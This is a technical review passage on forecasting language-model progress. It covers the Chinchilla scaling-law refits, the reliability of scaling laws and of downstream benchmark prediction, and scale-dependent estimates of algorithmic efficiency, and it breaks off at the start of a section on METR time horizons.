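Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best division of compute in three ways. Two of these, following the lowest loss across training curves and fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, supported about 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla. The third, fitting the five-constant loss formula, led to about 70.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit of the formula. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed data for 245 runs from a published plot, reading each network's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour. They left out five runs in which the network was trained on very little data for its size, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

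| | Published | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | About 70 | About 20 | |

The refit removed the disagreement between the three methods. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed that the disagreement arose because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. This changed the scale of the quantity being minimised, so the optimiser stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the main text added further error, raising the predicted data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

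The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. They had refitted the formula to many random resamples of their runs, but each search stopped near its starting point, so the estimates hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500.

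Checking only the predicted losses could easily have missed the fault. The published constants predict losses of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and the refitted constants predict 2.00 and 1.97. The two sets of predictions differ by less than 2%, but the amounts of data per parameter that they recommend differ by a factor of more than three.

In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the parabola method gives a biased answer even on artificial data without noise. The true curve of loss against size is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola, which is symmetric, misses the true minimum. If the tested sizes are centred on the best one, this bias shifts every estimate by the same factor and leaves the exponent correct. With the published Chinchilla constants, the shift is 0.3% when the sizes range from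 half to twice the best one, and 4.1% when they range from a sixteenth to 16 times.

Errors can be larger in real experiments. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the formula. If the direct fit is right, following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the compute in a run of Llama 3's size, or about $1.4 million. The two methods nearly agreed after Czech and colleagues removed the compute budgets where the tested model sizes were off-centre or the curve was almost flat.

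### Details missing from published studies

Other studies may contain similar faults that readers cannot detect. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantitative law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 shared their analysis code. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, the choice that mattered most in the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann.

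Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50 per scaling law. Only 13 of the 51 papers involved training a network with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate. They proposed a checklist covering the form of the law, training, data collection and fitting.

### Prediction errors across 485 models

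Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, measured how accurate scaling laws usually are. They fitted more than 1,000 laws using training records from 485 published models, and predicted the loss of the largest model in each family from the smaller ones. The best error they could typically get was about 4%. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%, so the laws predicted much of the improvement.

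Some of the remaining error comes from chance. Networks of the same design can differ in loss by up to 3.5% when they start from different random numbers, so a single unlucky run can distort a law fitted to a few networks. For example, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia network made some forecasts worse, even though it was closer in size to the target. Leaving runs out of the fit in turn did not identify the problem. Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five networks of different sizes, because several small ones can be more informative than one large one.

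They also found that including losses recorded partway through training improved the forecasts, even though the learning rate is still too high at that stage, which biases those losses. When the errors are several per cent, the extra points probably average out enough noise to outweigh the bias. Losses from the very start of training made the forecasts worse. For the OPT and Pythia families, discarding losses from the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

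Choshen and colleagues consider a 4% error good enough for many decisions, because published changes to training methods typically alter the loss by 4% to 50%. But a 4% error is far too large for deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. With the refitted constants, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 1.3%, although Chinchilla had about 19 times as much data per parameter.

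### Laws from very small networks

According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey by Li and colleagues found scaling laws unreliable when they were based on networks of 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie and colleagues attribute most of this unreliability to poor tuning rather than to the networks' small size. In their own study, a law fitted to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss at 268 million.

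Their main experiment used 867 random combinations of learning rate, batch size, warmup length and other settings at 4 million parameters, and 64 at 268 million. From eight points in each run, they branched off a short final phase in which the learning rate fell to almost zero, so each run gave eight properly finished results with different amounts of data.

Lourie and colleagues also counted parameters in six ways and obtained a reasonable law each time. They judged each law by how well it described the loss, so their result need not conflict with the re-analyses of Kaplan's work. As the Chinchilla refit showed, the recommended division of compute can shift greatly while the predicted loss barely changes.

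They then applied their method to an old design question: whether to place normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range, before or after each block of computation. The original transformer, the design behind most language models, placed them after each block (post-norm), while later versions placed them before it (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

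Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and tested them on the largest. They tried 128 combinations of settings per size for pre-norm, and between 128 and 512 for post-norm, which was harder to tune. They estimated that the comparison took about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters.

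Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the sizes tested. When the fitted curves were extended to larger sizes, pre-norm stayed ahead if the two designs were assumed to share a floor, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each had its own. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better near the tested sizes, where the laws are most reliable. They warn that comparing designs far beyond those sizes amounts to comparing two poorly known floors.

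The experiment recovered the accepted answer with little compute, but the researchers already knew that answer. A test on an open question would be more convincing, particularly because one reasonable extrapolation of the same data favoured the other design.

### Fits that the data cannot separate

Some forecasts remain undetermined even with better tuning and a more thorough search. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to four published sets of runs, including the rebuilt Chinchilla data. They looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

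Part of this spread arose because the usual fitting procedure didn't find the best fit, leaving the error 2% to 180% above its minimum. But the problem remained in an artificial example, where two fits differed by a factor of 75 in the compute required even though Mlodozeniec and Frei could guarantee that both were within 1% of the best possible.

Re-analysis can show that an apparent failure of extrapolation came from a fault in the small runs or in the fit. Kaplan's exponent came largely from miscounted and badly trained small networks, and the figure of 70 tokens per parameter came from a search that stopped early. In both cases, corrected small-scale data supported the advice that had worked for Chinchilla. However, the analysts already knew which exponent to expect, and it is easier to stop looking for faults once the expected number appears. When several fits agree on all the existing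 runs, researchers need a larger run to choose between them.

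## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss, and researchers disagree about how often predictions from smaller models are accurate.

### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The researcher first fits a scaling law that gives the loss L from compute, as in the loss forecasts described earlier. The second step fits a curve that gives the benchmark score S from the loss, often the logistic curve

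S = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing and a + b is the highest score the curve can reach. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply it rises. To forecast a larger model's score, the researcher puts its predicted loss into this curve.

The second step can enlarge an error from the first. Suppose guessing gives 25%, the ceiling is 100%, L₀ is 2 and k is 10. A model with a loss of 2.00 then scores 62.5%. If the loss forecast is 2% too high, at 2.04, the predicted score is 55%. At a loss of 2.5, where the curve is almost flat, the same error of 0.04 changes the predicted score by only 0.2 percentage points.

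The curve that converts loss to score can also be wrong. Suppose all the small models have losses of at least 2.3, so that none scores above 29%. An alternative curve with a ceiling of 62.5% and L₀ = 2.07 matches the original to within 0.2 points over that range. At a loss of 1.7, however, the original predicts 96% and the alternative 62%, and even a perfect loss forecast would not settle which is right.

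### How a smooth fall in loss can look like a sudden ability

Some tasks, such as long calculations, require many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has 40 steps, a model gets each one right with probability e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that step, and mistakes are independent. The model then gets the whole task right with probability e^(−40ℓ). In the table, ℓ is assumed to halve with every tenfold increase in compute.

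| Relative compute | Loss per step | One step right | All 40 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | 99% | 61% |

On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would almost certainly solve none and the third would solve about 2. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that the models lacked the ability, and then be surprised by the rise to 61%. Accuracy on single steps would have shown steady progress from the start.

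Lourie, Hu and Cho, whose study is described below, cite work in which some abilities still appeared suddenly under other metrics. Changing the metric also helps only if the researcher can identify the steps and measure the loss on them. The average loss on general text may be a poor indicator of how well a model performs a particular calculation.

### Averages and individual tasks

An influential early success, first circulated in 2024, predicted an average over many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text datasets. For the second step they used

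Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where Err is the average share of wrong answers and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. They predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as all the runs used in the fit.

The runs used to fit the error curve in the second step took about 11 times as much compute as those used to fit the loss law in the first, and included a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This avoided fitting noise, but it removed tasks on which progress might begin only at larger scales. They acknowledged that errors on individual tasks can be hard to predict.

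Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks. (Lourie and Cho later worked on the small-network experiments described in earlier sections.) Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 showed one of five patterns:

- Inverse: the score got worse as loss fell.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changed direction along the way.
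- Noisy: the score improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: the score had no clear relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stayed low and then rose sharply.

These results are compatible with the accurate forecast of the average, because the two studies included different tasks and because irregularities in single tasks can cancel out when averaged. A developer who cares about one ability can't rely on that cancellation. The 39% figure also comes from fairly small models, and some tasks that looked trendless or noisy might have shown a clear pattern across a wider range of models.

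### Conclusions that depend on the validation data

The second step needs a loss measured on some validation text, and there is no obvious rule for choosing that text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, and measured their loss on C4 and on code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Both training sets follow the same curve | C4 looks much better |
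| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code, while C4 is mostly ordinary web text. Training on RedPajama lowers the loss on code but may not improve performance on conversation as much. At equal loss on code, the model trained on C4 may therefore be better at reading. The models and their scores are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of validation text.

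Changes in the experimental set-up had similar effects. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with another project's on the ten tasks that both had used, and found different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, the score changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in the other project, which offered more answer choices. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, improved in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

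### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

One reply is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy Q to compute C with

−log Q = A / C^α

On multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The 40-step example follows this law exactly, with A = 16 and α = 0.30, so the law can describe a rise that looks sudden on an ordinary plot.

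They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs that spanned a 2,000-fold range of compute, and it predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

Krajewski and colleagues also compared direct laws with the two-step method. The averages they report match the results for five of the multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison probably leaves out the other seven.

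| Method | Average error on larger runs (points) | Typical error on fitted runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Direct law with one bend | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two steps, logistic curve from loss to score | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The paper attributes the two-step method's poor results to compounding errors. That is plausible, but the two-step fits were also less accurate on the fitted runs, which may explain part of the poor results. The law with one bend fit those runs most closely but did not give the most accurate forecasts.

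The fits leave out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. In the 40-step example, this rule would discard all runs below a relative compute of about 260, so a researcher with only smaller runs would have nothing to fit. Krajewski and colleagues report that forecasts become reliable only above a level of compute that varies by task.

The experiments also cover only one standard model design and training recipe. They exclude mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), models that look up documents, and models that handle images as well as text. They also exclude post-training, the further training that most released models undergo to follow instructions or reason better. The training data also matter, since models trained on C4 alone scored at chance level on code and mathematics, however well the law fitted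 their scores on general questions.

A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI also found that scores on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth.

### Learning the shape of the curve

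Lourie, Hu and Cho also worked on *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which offers an alternative that assumes no formula. It trained a small neural network to continue accuracy curves, using 144 published training runs and 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the accuracies from the first 20% of training and predicts the rest. It also receives the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens of validation text, because an average loss hides which tokens the model has learned to predict.

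The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the curves. The network's 80% intervals contained 78% of the results. On 13 tasks left out of its training, it also did better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks.

Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss. But the curves did not use the run's own early accuracies, which help predict its later accuracy. About 90% of the improvement remained when the network received only past accuracies and no token probabilities. A general-purpose network for continuing learning curves also received the early accuracies but did only about as well as the logistic curves, so training on language-model runs seems to have helped.

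This method has a narrower use than the others because it needs the first fifth of the large run. It can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks and openly published models. Within those limits, it predicted scores well for unfamiliar designs, whereas the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on new model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones.

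### Bends that lie beyond the data

Other researchers keep a formula but make it more flexible. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth bends:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the error or another measure of performance, x is the quantity being increased (such as compute or training data), and a is the limit that y approaches. On logarithmic axes, c₀ is the initial slope, dᵢ is the position of bend i, cᵢ is the change in slope there, and fᵢ sets how gradual the bend is. Because the slope can change sign, the formula can describe a score that gets worse before it improves.

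In tests against four simpler formulas, it gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. But the fitted runs normally included the region around a bend, so these tests mostly show that the formula can continue a curve after the bend has begun. In experiments by Krajewski and colleagues, a version with one bend was more accurate than the simple power law on six of the twelve benchmarks and less accurate on the other six.

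A sharp bend barely changes the results of smaller runs. For a single bend at x = d, with c₁ = 1 and f₁ = 0.1, the factor that represents the bend is 0.9999 at half of d, 0.93 at d and 0.50 at twice d. Runs up to half of d would therefore look the same, to within one part in 10,000, whether the bend was at d, at ten times d or absent. A gradual bend is easier to detect. With f₁ = 1, the factor is already 0.67 at half of d.

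Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training networks to add four-digit numbers. The scaling curve bent sharply at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included networks trained on at least 720 examples, even though each data point averaged more than 1,000 runs. In a noise-free simulation, they still needed data from about 415 examples or more. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp bend that lies far enough beyond the data.

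*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several inputs, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. The position of a bend in one input can now depend on the others. A bend that appears when a small model trains for longer could then help locate the corresponding bend for a larger model, but only if the fitted runs contain some sign of it.

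### The best score attainable with a given amount of compute

The methods above predict the result of a particular training recipe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026) instead estimate how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of compute, whatever recipe they use. They combined about 5,000 published evaluations with about 2,400 of their own. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, so about 2% of models should score above it.

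Zhang and colleagues chose a high percentile because the best score can be misleading. One model with a billion parameters scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The outlier may have been trained on the test questions, although the researchers did not investigate the cause.

To test whether the boundary changes over time, they grouped models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested each fit on the next period.

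| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | Moved upwards |

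"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is much better at detecting a boundary that is too low than one that is too high, because the share cannot exceed 100%. A second measure was also stable on these four benchmarks, but it penalises a boundary only lightly for being too high.

The test also measures stability over time rather than extrapolation in compute, because Zhang and colleagues used only the range of compute that both periods covered. A stable boundary is less surprising because many of the newer models were new versions of old ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, was the base for more than 100 models in every period. A harder test used models released up to March 2026, some of them built on new bases. On most benchmarks, the old boundaries still lay above the best scores, but several models exceeded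 the boundary for MATH Level 5, mainly at high compute.

The boundary moved most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where post-training raised scores substantially. Post-training raised scores much less on the other four benchmarks. The curve's only input is the compute used in the main training run, so better post-training can raise a score without changing that input. Omitting post-training does little harm to the predictions until post-training changes, as with expected inflation in Lucas's example.

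The boundary moves much more over time when the input is model size instead of compute. In a separate fit by size and date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models. It rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks whose boundary is stable when the input is compute. Part of the difference is probably that newer models of the same size were trained on more text and so used more compute.

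An older version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks, gave less stable results. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third period, scores had levelled off on all six benchmarks, and only MMLU still showed a clear benefit from more compute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other benchmarks had become too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

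## Algorithmic progress measured at one scale and applied at another

Better training methods let developers achieve more with the same compute, so a forecast that looks several years ahead has to allow for them. Most forecasts do this with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = A × T

Here T is training compute and A is an efficiency multiplier. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, A triples.

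Suppose T grows fivefold a year and A threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the forecaster uses a fitted curve to convert it into a loss or a capability score. If a chip shortage stopped T from growing, the formula would still give threefold annual growth in effective compute. That result assumes that A grows at the same rate at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, acknowledges that efficiency might improve faster for runs of 10²⁵ operations than for runs of 10²¹. It has too little data to test this, so it assumes a single rate.

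### Estimates of the two growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year, but there are signs that it could slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer would not be worthwhile. Developers could compensate by using more chips per run.

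The growth of A is much less certain. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from the improvement that compute does not explain. One approach tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Another fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated threefold growth a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 after a later data update. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold growth.

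Anson Ho, who co-wrote both papers, gives a personal best guess of tenfold, including post-training, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability.

Ho also points out that the statistical models falsely assume every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Ho cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times too high.

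The fast estimates are also hard to explain by known inventions. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the visible differences between the two designs could account for a gain that large.

### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure derived from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They first ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

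| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of encoding word order | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 times |

Multiplying gains measured in separate ablations exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas the separate ablations implied a factor of 3.55. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern network than in the network it was designed for.

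Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the transformer. The gains measured separately multiplied to 21.7, but the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Drawing on other studies, they estimated that improvements they had not tested would contribute less than a factor of 10. That puts the total gain at this scale under 100, far short of 22,000.

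### How different exponents change the comparison

Gundlach and colleagues next trained both designs at a series of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to more than 25 times at a loss of 4.4. Its loss fell faster as compute increased, so the two fitted scaling laws have different exponents:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 C^(−0.067)

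C is training compute, as in the earlier scaling laws. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times the transformer's compute an LSTM needs:

R = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The exponent of C in this ratio is about 0.39, so R grows with C, as the table shows. If the two laws had the same exponent, the exponent of C would be zero and R would be the same at every scale, as the usual definition of effective compute assumes.

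| Transformer's compute (operations) | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.70 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10²³ | 2.53 | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 7,900 |

Both rows compare the same two algorithms. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by 2.4, even though neither algorithm changes. One researcher can therefore correctly measure a modest gain in small experiments while another correctly measures a very large one in the largest models.

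Small differences in exponents also matter when extrapolating this far. The modern transformer has an exponent of 0.093, and a version with 2017-style components has an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible, which it is within the range of their experiments. But if the trends were extended from 10¹⁶ to 10²³ operations, the difference would roughly double the modern version's advantage.

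They identify one other important change whose benefit depends on scale, the switch from Kaplan's division of compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's. Allowing for the growth in compute, they first calculated a total gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, with the two scale-dependent changes together contributing a factor of 2,700. Because the gains multiply, they compare logarithms, and log 2,700 is 89% of log 6,930. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360 but leaves the share almost unchanged. The revised total is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, tokenizers and many small innovations might explain the rest.

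The apparent rate of progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers, using 4.2 times as much compute each year as the year before, and this design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. With the exponents above, the models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 75% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. An analyst who used LSTMs as the reference would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer had kept the same algorithm.

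### Forecasts for fixed or slower compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw a consequence for forecasts. They study whether AI systems that help with AI research could make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The standard model is

capability = A × T

where capability is an index that would rise in proportion to compute if algorithms stayed the same. Researchers estimate A by dividing the index by T. Cunningham and colleagues call this model misspecified because past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. They offer an extreme alternative:

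capability = min(A, T) × T

A and T are in comparable units here. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. If compute then stays fixed, capability cannot exceed T².

Under the alternative, a historical rate can mislead. If developers already know algorithms good enough for much larger runs than they can afford, and they invent nothing more, a fivefold yearly increase in T still raises capability 25-fold a year. An analyst using the standard model would divide by T and conclude that algorithms are improving fivefold a year. When compute stops growing, the standard model predicts that this improvement will continue, while the alternative predicts no further progress. Both models fit the earlier record equally well because nobody measured A independently of T.

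Actual algorithms probably lie between these extremes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares total efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 at growing and fixed compute, using the first version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues. For frontier models, whose compute was growing, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even the slower figure overstates the steady rate, since almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

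The difference affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international limit of 10²⁴ operations, whose proponents expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations using today's methods. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's work for small scales, it would match a run of only 7.6 × 10²⁴, and the limit would remain effective for much longer. But the slower rate comes from experiments far below 10²⁴ operations, so applying it at the limit is also an extrapolation.

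Cunningham and colleagues suggest that progress at fixed compute might be faster than the historical record implies, because researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs in the expectation that compute would keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We therefore can't infer the rate of progress under fixed compute from a period when compute was growing, but the record doesn't show that the rate would be zero. Cunningham and colleagues still use the multiplicative model and threefold growth a year in their calibration, and they state scale dependence as a caveat.

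### How strong the evidence is

Cunningham and colleagues write that the results of Gundlach and colleagues "conclusively" show that the standard model is wrong. The experiments show that a constant ratio fails for LSTMs and transformers at small scales, but they give much less evidence about the size of the effect at the frontier. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the first version of the study extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute.

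In the revised paper, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations as measured, moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The statistical uncertainty in each exponent is much smaller, at most 0.001. Tuning is a more serious source of error. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

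The two scaling laws also share a floor of 1.9. If LSTMs had a higher floor, no amount of compute would let them match a large enough transformer, and the ratio would become infinite. Gundlach and colleagues found floors close to 1.9 when they fitted each design separately. This supports the shared value, but small networks are a weak test of it.

Most of the calculated gain comes from one change of architecture. The gain from the other scale-dependent change, in the division of compute, was calculated rather than measured by experiment. The calculation uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, which came from the search that stopped too early. At 10²³ operations, those constants imply a gain of about seven times, while the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues imply about four.

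Other omissions could make scale dependence stronger or weaker. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain increases with compute, one estimating it at sevenfold for 10²² operations and the other at twentyfold for 10²⁰. It also cites evidence that filtering training data helps at low compute but hurts at high compute. A small experiment would therefore overestimate the value of filtering for a large run.

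Ho mainly objects that the experiments leave out better data and post-training. Training a small model on a larger model's output, known as distillation, can greatly reduce the small model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 with little growth in training compute. Algorithms that need more compute to show their benefit cannot easily explain that improvement, but better data might.

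Efficiency estimates based only on loss also miss much of the effect of post-training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the held-out loss of several of the company's models before post-training. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models.

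Nobody has yet measured how the benefit of post-training varies with compute. Forethought expects the benefit to increase with scale, because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and a model that is too small rarely succeeds. The effect of scale is hard to isolate in an experiment because post-training follows many choices about data and earlier training.

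## Trend lines fitted to the abilities of released AI systems

Forecasters can fit a trend to what released systems can do instead of estimating compute and algorithmic efficiency separately. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The date is the forecast's only input, so a single rate combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms and better post-training.

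### Two fits in sequence

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), people typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts every task several times.

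The first fit is a logistic curve for each system:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

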